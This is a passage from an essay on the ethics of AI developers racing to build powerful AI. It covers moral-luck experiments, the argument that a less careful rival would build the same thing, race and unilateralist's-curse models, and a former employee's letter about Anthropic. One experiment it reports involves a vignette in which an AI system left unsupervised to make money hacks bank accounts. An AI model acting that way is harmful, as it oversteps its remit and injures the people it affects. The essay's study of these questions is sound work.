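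Christiano drew a different complaint from Wilkins (2026), who argues in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* that staying on OpenAI's board undermines his position, and asks why people with such beliefs aren't "ripping the wires out of the walls". But it is reasonable for a worried person to sit on the safety committee. Christiano also said on the podcast that developers should immediately stop improving their training algorithms, because "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have copied most of that work. He thought fixing security would take at least some months, and possibly six to 12. He is asking his own company to give something up, which is roughly what someone with his estimate should do. If OpenAI doesn't stop, people can fairly ask what he did about it as a board member.

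Being honest about a risk doesn't excuse a leader for taking it. A bus driver who warns his passengers that the brakes may fail has treated them better than one who keeps quiet, but he still shouldn't drive off. It would be fairer to judge a leader's decision to build or release a model by the evidence available to anyone in her position, however worried she is. Her honesty can count in her favour separately. What she says about the risk should also affect what she has to explain, though journalists now mostly put the hard questions to leaders who admit to being worried. If she puts the risk at 25%, she should explain why carrying on is better than stopping and which precautions match that figure. If she says it is "very low", she should publish the reasons for her confidence.

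### How people judge in practice

Psychology experiments suggest that people will not judge AI leaders purely on the evidence those leaders had. In Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment, people were much readier to say that an indifferent company chairman harmed the environment intentionally than that he helped it intentionally. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the blame he deserved for the harm at 4.8 on average, and the praise he deserved for the help at 1.4. In 2018, Richard Klein's team repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people for the Many Labs 2 project and found a slightly bigger gap than Knobe had. An AI leader who foresees both cures and cyberattacks can therefore expect much more blame for the attacks than credit for the cures.

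The answer also depends on which question people are asked. In one story from Fiery Cushman's *Crime and Punishment* (2008), a woman is welding metal in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed her next move would burn it, and whether it did. People judged how wrong her behaviour was mainly by what she believed and wanted, but when judging how much blame or punishment she deserved, they also considered whether her partner was hurt. Many people would presumably agree that Heron's and Plover's releases were equally wrong but still want to punish only Plover.

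Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that results influence even judgements of how well somebody reasoned. In their 1988 paper *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, students read about a doctor who recommends a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. They thought the doctor had reasoned better if the patient lived than if the patient died, even though they knew everything the doctor knew. The students they asked about this said results shouldn't affect such ratings. People will probably remember Anthropic's strategy as wiser than it was if it works and more foolish than it was if it fails.

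*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports an experiment in which people in Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer hadn't run the tests. About 80 people read each version, and they blamed the two developers to a similar degree. If that holds generally, ordinary people are closer to Smith than to Rosen, and a company doesn't reduce its blame by skipping the tests.

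The experiment isn't a clean test of that, though, because the user also changed between the versions. In one story he only asked the AI to make money and left it unsupervised. In the story with the ignored tests he ordered the hacking, which may have drawn some blame away from the developer who knew. With so few readers, the researchers could also easily have missed a modest difference.

Carro and Lagnado also found that mentioning the developer made people blame the user less, but hardly changed how much they blamed the AI. Blame that falls on a machine may not reach anyone who can pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors and considered accidents involving AI, such as a scammer's fake kidnapping call and a loss of data. About 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI itself. The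 researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of counting, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim rather than all of it going to the company that deployed the AI. Company leaders who describe their models as having minds of their own may benefit from this, whether or not they intend to.

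Findings like these show what people think, and people can be wrong. Baron and Hershey's students rejected their own way of judging when asked about it. In Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery's *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), people who read only about an unlucky person judged that person more harshly than others judged a lucky one, but most of those who saw both cases side by side blamed the two equally. Somebody who reads only about Plover's disaster may therefore make a judgement that she would withdraw if she also knew about Heron.

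Responding to results is not necessarily a mistake, however. The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1989 that punishing only those whose gambles end in harm may amount to a lottery that everyone who takes the gamble has to enter. Heron's and Plover's chief executives would then face the same penalty, a 5% chance of ruin, though only Plover's would be ruined. Whether such a lottery is fair is a moral question that surveys of public support cannot answer.

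## Does it count in a developer's favour that a less careful rival would build the same thing?

A leader who puts the risk of disaster at 25% can still believe that her company reduces that risk, if she thinks a less careful one would otherwise take its place. AI leaders have argued this way since the race began. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody was likely to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. OpenAI was founded that December. Anthropic came next, and its founders expected to be more careful than OpenAI. Musk later started xAI, partly because he distrusted both OpenAI and Google.

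AI leaders who say a less careful rival would build the same thing are making a claim about their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if they had acted otherwise. A burglar could make a similar argument about an unlocked house, since another burglar would have come along eventually. The leaders' defence is better than his because they claim to do the dangerous thing more safely than whoever would replace them.

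### The race to the top

Amodei has developed this defence furthest. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, he wrote that Anthropic could "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing how to build AI responsibly. On this account, Anthropic does more than fill a place that a careless company would have taken. Customers and recruits come to expect its precautions, so competitors adopt them too, and legislators can point to a successful company that already follows them. Amodei also says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.

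The clearest example of the race to the top came in September 2026, when Altman pledged to match Amodei's offer to outside evaluators. OpenAI has delivered only part of what he pledged, and presented that part as fulfilling its White House accord, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Still, OpenAI probably wouldn't have offered as much that autumn if its main competitor had offered nothing.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hesitant. At the end of October 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. A frontier developer can study the strongest models, show the public when they behave alarmingly, and call for regulation with unusual credibility, and Carlsmith thinks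 Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He expects this to outweigh the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race, so he thinks the company is good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

He also sees how the comparison could mislead him. If Anthropic didn't exist, many of its staff might be doing useful safety work at other companies, at nonprofits or in government. He is also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

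Carlsmith concedes an unusual amount in the essay. He thinks that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In his view, medical and economic benefits don't justify such a risk, and the only viable justification is that somebody else may build superintelligence anyway. He notes that people can give bad versions of this argument, such as one based on wanting to be part of the action. One reader commented that the essay reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently.

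If Carlsmith is right, almost the whole case for building superintelligence rests on a claim about what other people would do.

### Putting numbers on it

The defence can be written as a formula. Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to enter a race that a less careful rival would otherwise win. Then:

*net reduction in risk = (rise in the chance that the careful firm leads) × (rival's risk − careful firm's risk) − risk added by speeding everyone up*

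A company that really is safer than its rival can still make a catastrophe more likely by competing with it. Suppose that entering the race raises by 0.3 the careful firm's chance of being ahead when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the rival is ahead then and 15% if the careful firm is. Suppose also that an extra competitor makes everyone hurry, which adds 2 percentage points to the risk. The better chance of a safer leader lowers the risk by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points, but the hurry raises it by 2, so the risk rises by half a point overall.

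Small changes in the estimates can reverse the result.

| Case | Rise in chance of leading | Rival's risk | Careful firm's risk | Added by speed | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 20% | 15% | 2 points | −0.5 points |
| Entering does more to decide who leads | 0.5 | 20% | 15% | 2 points | +0.5 points |
| The firm is much safer | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 2 points | +1.0 point |
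| The firm speeds others up less | 0.3 | 20% | 15% | 1 point | +0.5 points |
| The firm cuts corners to stay ahead | 0.3 | 20% | 18% | 2 points | −1.4 points |
| Everyone's AI is far more dangerous | 0.3 | 80% | 75% | 2 points | −0.5 points |

With the other numbers unchanged, the careful firm breaks even if entering raises its chance of leading by 0.4, if its own risk is about 13.3%, or if the speed it adds raises risk by only 1.5 points. The last row shows that a firm can't justify entering merely by pointing out how terrible its rival would be, because the case depends on how much better the firm would be than that rival.

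The row about cutting corners concerns a firm that enters the field because it is more careful than its rivals. The firm must stay near the front to do any good, but every safeguard it drops to keep up narrows the difference in care that justified its entry.

This formula leaves out Amodei's main claim, that Anthropic makes its rivals safer. Suppose that in the starting case the rival still leads 70% of the time, but the careful firm's example has lowered the rival's risk from 20% to 19%. That cuts overall risk by a further 0.7 points, so the firm's entry now lowers the risk by 0.2 points instead of raising it by 0.5. The strategy may therefore depend less on Anthropic winning than on others copying it. But if competition pushed the rival's risk up to 21% instead, the firm's entry would raise overall risk by 1.2 points.

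### What evidence exists for the inputs

The companies' positions in the race are the easiest part to observe. Anthropic had its Mythos models months before their general release, so it can evidently lead. But a careful leader also needs a lead long enough to take precautions. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people want. CA23 infers that Anthropic would then let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that ends the danger from everyone else. CA23 calls this strategy deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic looks likely to end up with a lead of less than a month.

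Which company is ahead would matter less if its lead were only three weeks. If making a powerful system safe takes a year, a company with that lead will do little better than one with no lead.

There is some evidence that Anthropic is safer than its competitors. It had the highest grade in this summer's AI Safety Index, and CA23 considers its models "obviously less prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning they misbehave less in everyday ways. Nobody knows how well this evidence predicts the safety of a superintelligent system. Carlsmith thinks every developer on course to build one is betting on luck or on help from weaker AI systems that may themselves be faulty, or is doing something worse. If Anthropic and OpenAI are making the same bet with similar chances of success, the gap between their risks could be much less than five points.

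Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field. Amodei admits that it has some effect, and Zarkesh (2026), who left Anthropic's research staff, calls the effect significant in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Even with an exact figure in months, estimating the added risk would require judging how well researchers and governments would have used that time.

Leaders also make these estimates about their own companies. Suppose the careful firm's chief executive is 80% sure that her company is five points safer than its rival, but sees a 20% chance that it is five points more dangerous. The expected gap is then three points rather than five, and the gain from leading falls from 1.5 points to 0.9. At most one developer can be the safest, so a leader who thinks hers is should consider how many other leaders think the same of theirs.

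With inputs this uncertain, the formula can't establish whether Anthropic has made the world safer, but it can still help two people find where they disagree. Someone who defends Anthropic's existence because its models behave well and someone who condemns it for speeding up the race may agree that both things are true and disagree only about how large each effect is.

### George and the weapons laboratory

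Even if the expected outcome is better when the company builds the system than when a rival does, that might not be enough to justify building it. Bernard Williams gave an example of why in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a chemistry doctorate. His health is poor, jobs are scarce, and his wife's work is putting a strain on their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to a man without such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

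A utilitarian apparently has to tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive more slowly. Williams denied that this was obviously the right answer. He thought each person is specially responsible for what he does, as opposed to what he fails to prevent others from doing. If George had to set aside his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans made that useful, they would hardly be his any more. Williams called this demand an attack on George's integrity.

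Many AI researchers face a choice like George's. They think nobody should be building superintelligence, and friends tell them that if they turn down a job at a frontier developer, it will go to someone who worries less. Williams gives them a reason to refuse even if the friends are right. Williams's objection is much less of a problem for Amodei, who has spent most of his career building powerful AI, evidently wants to, and isn't being asked to give up his convictions to do it.

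George also differs from Amodei in that he would do good by working slowly, because each month he delays is a month without the weapon. Anthropic can't work slowly, since its strategy requires it to be at the frontier. It resembles a George who sets up his own weapons laboratory, hires the best chemists in the country and makes each discovery before the zealous man does, hoping that other laboratories will copy his safety rules. They might, but "someone else would have done it anyway" is a weaker defence for this George than for the original, because some of the work would have happened later without him.

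### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought there was something seedy about a scientist who develops weapons and says that somebody else would do it otherwise, but he found it hard to say what was wrong with the reasoning. If the replacement would do identical work, the scientist's refusal does nothing to prevent the weapons. Glover advised looking for effects that the excuse leaves out. For example, a respected scientist who takes the job may make it easier for colleagues to take similar ones.

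Glover also separated this excuse from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits come to a village where 100 unarmed people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he hasn't perceptibly harmed anyone, yet all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that people should count their share of a harm even when nobody could notice it. Likewise, a developer that admits to speeding up AI a little should count that contribution when it weighs the effects of its work, even if other companies did most of the rest.

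Glover criticised the view, which he took from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world so long as it doesn't come through me. Someone who follows this rule can leave the people hurt by a project worse off by refusing to take part in it. Glover would probably have wanted Carlsmith's comparison of the two worlds worked out properly, including the side effects.

Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic shows how much the side effects can matter. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first big funding round in 2021 although he fears that AI could end humanity. His policy is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He says that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic without him. Any profit also lets him give more away, and if AI advances quickly, his shares will be worth most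 when the world most needs his donations.

Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic could have replaced his money, but it is less clear that it could have replaced his endorsement. The computer scientist Wei Dai declined a chance to invest, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn says the worry about signalling gave him pause too, and that having investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped with early recruitment. Money from a venture capitalist would have bought the same computers, but it wouldn't have reassured many safety researchers who were nervous about joining the company.

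Tallinn doesn't claim to know whether investing in Anthropic did more good than harm, but a world in which he had declined doesn't look obviously better to him. He has also acknowledged a practical flaw in his policy, since he can't give away the value of shares he can't sell. If dangerous AI had arrived while Anthropic was still private, much of the money he meant for safety would have come too late.

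### Dirty hands

A leader may be right to join the race and still have done something she should answer for. Michael Walzer defended this possibility in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). He imagined a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war, then learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital that will go off within 24 hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. Walzer thought that the politician does what he ought to do but is still guilty of a moral crime, and that a good man in his position would know he was guilty.

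Walzer thought private anguish was not enough, because it is too easy to claim and too hard for others to check. He preferred the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who think they are right to kill and also that they should die for it. Ideally, he thought, politicians with dirty hands would also face a public penalty, but he saw no authority that would reliably impose one.

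If building AI that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, but not building it would be worse, then AI leaders have dirty hands in Walzer's sense. So far they have received something closer to a reward than a penalty. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, asks whether it changes the moral equation "if you get paid billions of dollars along the way". The money doesn't change the equation, because the leaders' wealth doesn't in itself make a catastrophe more likely. But it gives them a powerful reason to overestimate how much safer they are than their rivals. It also means that they can't point to any sacrifice they have made. A leader who took Walzer seriously might give up access to most of her shares until the outcome was clear, or accept personal liability for harm.

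Walzer's politician also has two excuses the AI leaders lack. Voters chose him to make such decisions, and he didn't plant the bombs. The leaders appointed themselves, and the race they say they can't stop consists largely of their own companies.

### When every rival says the same

In late 2026 several writers publicly debated this defence. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticised the view that a safety-minded company must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever its rivals do. His first choice is a global pause. If that fails, he wants the developers that take alignment seriously to get as far ahead as possible, agree on a pause among themselves, and spend their joint lead on alignment research. They would release a superintelligence at the last moment before less careful companies caught up, because waiting until then would let them use very advanced AI for the research.

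The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who counts Scott Alexander among his heroes, replied to him in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compared this plan with a much more aggressive statement from an American technology entrepreneur and thought that the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the argument is that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should hurry to build it before the bad guys do. Alexander's version is gentler and more thoughtful, but a developer who wants to dominate the world could adopt it unchanged.

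The defence can still be sound when two developers each call the other less careful, because one of them may be right. But their claims alone give no reason to trust either of them, so outsiders need to inspect their safeguards and records. It also matters that several developers are making the same judgement separately, because the one with the most optimistic estimate will go ahead first, a pattern that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

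Some people go further and argue that a company should follow whatever policy it would want everyone in its position to follow. If all the developers would be safer stopping together, each should stop. Tallinn accepts that this is a fair criticism of his investments. Carlsmith replies that some competitors plan to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't be part of a shared policy and couldn't influence them. That is a good answer where such competitors exist, but it doesn't cover competitors who would slow down if Anthropic did. Altman and Musk both said in September that they supported slowing down, and if they meant it, this excuse is weaker.

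Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, objects to this whole calculation. He thinks it is wrong in itself to build something that might kill everyone, and that anybody who continues needs "a damn good reason". People who agree with him often compare the race to murder. If two gangs are planning to kill Bob, a third party may not try to kill him first, even by a method he is slightly more likely to survive. A defender of Anthropic could answer that the company is more like a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who will probably die without it. But a surgeon may operate without consent only if the patient can't be asked, and Bob can be asked.

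The comparison with Bob is also imperfect, since nobody at Anthropic is trying to kill anyone. Most people would allow a stranger to drag an unconscious man from a burning car even if moving him might break his neck. The rule against endangering people has an exception for rescues, and the dispute is about whether Anthropic is carrying out a rescue or helping to create the danger. Mowshowitz at least seems right about the burden of proof, because a company whose best estimate is a gain of half a point, with a margin of error of several points, doesn't have a damn good reason.

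### The duty to make the excuse false

The defence treats the rival's behaviour as something nobody can change. Amodei came close to this view in January 2026, when he described humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" in the opening of *The Adolescence of Technology*. So8res sums up the leaders' excuse as saying that they cannot stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors, and replies that taking on the job brings "an even greater responsibility" to change the circumstances.

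This seems the best of the objections, because it applies even if the defence is sound. A man who joins a lynch mob to keep the beating from becoming fatal may be doing the right thing, but only if he also uses every chance to send the others home. If he lets those chances pass, people will start to suspect that he came for the beating. A leader who says "someone else would build it" should likewise work to make that untrue, and outsiders can check whether she does. Amodei's call for a slower pace and his offer to outside evaluators count in his favour. The weak draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress counts against him, since binding rules for everyone are the most obvious way to restrain less careful rivals.

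Besides stopping for good or racing on, a developer could pause temporarily. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a straw man. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one frontier developer stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if no one else follows. He doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because a company that had made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies rarely do.

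A conditional pause could be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful firm pauses for three months and that the risk is five points higher if a rival leads instead. If its rivals ignore the pause, the firm's chance of leading falls by 0.05, which raises the risk by 0.25 points. If they follow, the extra time for safety work lowers the risk by 2 points. The pause then lowers the expected risk as long as the chance that they follow is above one in nine. A leader who says that her rivals would never follow is making a factual claim, and a short pause is one of the few ways to test it. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is a small test of this sort.

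*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's later reply to Buterin. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is one among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one. Pace finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful and rejects his comparisons with backing the lesser of two evils. Pace and Alexander agree on the best outcome but disagree about what a safety-minded company may do if nobody arranges it.

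### Which verdicts the defence can support

At best, the argument about rivals shows that a company was justified in entering the race or staying in it. Even that requires evidence that the company's participation reduces risk overall, and that there is no better option, such as a conditional pause. The argument doesn't justify everything the company does afterwards, so each release has to be compared with what a rival would have done. A developer can't justify publishing a model's weights by saying that a rival would have sold access to a similar model, because the rival could have withdrawn that access later.

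Whether a developer's entry into the AI race is justified is a separate question from how much credit or blame its leader deserves. Otto Lind, the invented security salesman who wants hospitals to panic, might enter purely for money and happen to displace somebody worse. His entry might be justified because it would make a catastrophe less likely, but he would deserve no credit for it. Marta Quill might enter after a careful estimate, checked by outsiders, that her company would lower the risk by half a point. If her company instead raised the risk by half a point, the world would have been better off without it, but she would deserve little blame. She would deserve much more if she had never asked anyone outside the company to check her figures.

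A leader's character would show most clearly if the argument about less careful rivals no longer held. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may reach a point where it should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. Because of the commercial momentum against doing so, he is less confident than he would like to be that it would. A leader who builds only because of her rivals ought to be able to say in advance what would make her stop.

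A regulator has no reason to leave a careful company alone just because a less careful rival would build the same thing. If the company is building because its rival is reckless, a rule that restrains both removes that reason, and the careful company should welcome it. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should be ready to support the right sort of rule, even though it would stop Anthropic too.

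## Why might developers who all mean well still release too much?

Even if every developer were careful and wanted only what was best for everyone, some would still misjudge the risks of a release. Competition could also push all of them to take risks that none would take without rivals.

### One mistake is enough

When several people could each do something that affects everyone, the one who does it is usually the one with the highest opinion of it, and that person may well have overestimated its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They use the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they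 multiplied and became one of the country's most hated pests. Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Suppose that Tern, the invented company, and four others have each trained a model that finds flaws in hospital software. Each wants to publish its model's weights only if that would do more good than harm. None of them knows the true value of publishing, so each makes an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within one point of the truth.

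Now suppose the true value is −1, so publishing would do harm. A company publishes by mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability *p* of 0.16. It holds back with probability 0.84. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 0.42, so the chance that at least one publishes is 0.58. For *N* companies, the formula is:

*chance that a harmful release happens = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

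One company would make this harmful release 16% of the time. The chance that at least one company makes it is 29% with two companies, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. The companies all mean well, and their estimates are right on average, but whether the release happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

The curse matters most in close cases. If the true value were −2, at least one of five companies would make the release only 11% of the time. Having several companies helps when a release would do good. If the true value were +1, a single company would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, but five would almost never all hold back.

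The unilateralist's curse is worst for acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. Bostrom and colleagues point out that reversible acts still carry a milder form of it, since the harm may come before anyone notices the mistake.

The same arithmetic makes a joint pause harder to reach, because any one developer can block it. Suppose a pause would be worth +1 and each of five developers supports it only if its own estimate is positive. Each has an 84% chance of supporting it, so all five agree only 42% of the time. Well-meaning developers can therefore release models too soon and also fail to agree on a worthwhile pause.

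### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation who are acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They could share their evidence and reasoning first. They could also demand a higher estimate before acting, as sensible bidders do when they bid less than they think an item is worth. In one version of the model, each agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four. Or they could "comply in action, defy in thought", letting the group decide and going along with its decision while still disagreeing.

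The table shows how some of these rules would work for the five companies.

| Rule | Harmful release (−1) happens | Good release (+1) happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | 58% | over 99% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One company, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The five average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

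Scientists have paused research together before. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the agreement until February 1975, when the Asilomar Conference produced guidelines for resuming the work.

The figures in the table assume that developers make independent errors, which is unlikely because they use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. If all five companies made the same error, they would release the harmful model no more often than one company would, but a vote would not help because they would all vote the same way. Shared optimism would be worse. If every company overestimated the value of the release by an extra point, at least one would release the model 97% of the time, and half the time a majority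 would favour releasing it. A 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) treats optimism as a separate problem from the curse, since it can mislead even an agent with no rivals.

Developers also learn from each other. Suppose good and bad releases are equally common, and Tern estimates the value of a release at +1. High estimates are often too high, so the expected value based on that estimate alone is about +0.5. If Tern learned that the other four companies had all judged the release harmful, the expected value would drop to about −0.5, and Tern should hold back. But once one company has published, the others may conclude that publishing is safe, when that company may simply have been too optimistic.

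Deference can also block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed that the American military position in Vietnam was hopeless, although most colleagues with access presumably opposed a leak. An AI researcher who thinks her company is hiding a danger could be in the same position. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much historical progress seems to have come from people who defied the majority, though they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

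Who gets a vote also matters. A vote among companies able to release a frontier model would leave out everyone who thought such models too dangerous to build, and billions of people a release might affect. The 2013 draft also warns that conformity could help powerful groups, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, coordinate for bad ends. Companies that can agree on what to release might also agree to shut out smaller competitors.

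### A race with no villains

Unlike the five companies in the previous example, real developers care who publishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could make them less careful.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

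Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety a little, its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ* times that amount. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

*s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)*

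If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, for example, teams take every precaution when there are two of them, but when there are five they choose a safety level of only 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster.

The next table keeps *μ* at 2 and shows the chance of disaster when teams know different amounts.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
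|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these cases, the danger rises with more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of their capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If the teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it lowers its safety level until the runner-up would gain nothing by taking more risks to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster.

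Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. When precautions slow teams down a lot relative to differences in skill and enmity is low, the race can be safer if everyone's capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

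Some of the assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' model fit the AI industry in 2026 quite well. A few companies are close together, and one that takes precautions can lose its lead, as Anthropic found when it held back Mythos. Each company can also get a rough idea of its rivals' abilities from the AI systems they make public. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release systems repeatedly and can learn from accidents. Customers may also prefer a careful company, which is part of the idea behind the race to the top. The model also leaves out governments and doesn't let teams make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend them, along with mergers and efforts to build trust.

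Agreements between companies could make it less dangerous for them to know more about each other. In November, OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity, which gave competitors more information about its progress and, in the race model, could make everyone less careful. But OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed making the figures part of a common standard, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing certain capability thresholds. According to Sina's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026), OpenAI accepted that competitors would learn from the figures but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The publication will probably do more good if companies agree on such limits than if they only use it to see who is ahead.

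In this model, a team that sincerely believes the world would be far worse off in a rival's hands has high enmity (*e*), even without greed or hatred. It cuts the same corners as a team that just wants to win.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh thinks something like this has happened at Anthropic. He joined in October 2024 to work on training AI to use computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team. About three months after leaving, he published a letter to former colleagues, dated 26 November and updated on 1 December. In it, he writes that he left partly because he had lost confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

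Zarkesh believes Anthropic's founders sincerely thought the world would be safer if the people building AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He also thinks the company selects altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world.

His argument starts from that belief. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, altruism seems to require keeping it ahead. Staff can then more easily justify safety compromises that keep the company at the frontier, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might make it fall behind. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up its progress, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

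Zarkesh gives two examples of safety policies that he thinks gave way to competition. One is the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February. The other is Anthropic's decision to end zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't keep business customers' data. Anthropic later reversed that decision. He presumably counts the reversal as a loss for safety because stored data can help a company find misuse.

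He thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race considerably by advancing the frontier, helping Chinese developers who distil its models, and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He is more worried that its "dogmatic and hawkish views" of competitors and China have made cooperation harder. He thinks the two harms are connected because Anthropic justifies building ever stronger models largely by saying it can't trust anyone else to lead. "The more charitable Anthropic becomes in its view of its competitors," he writes, the harder it becomes to justify accelerating for the sake of safety. The company therefore has an ongoing reason to think badly of Sam Altman and OpenAI.

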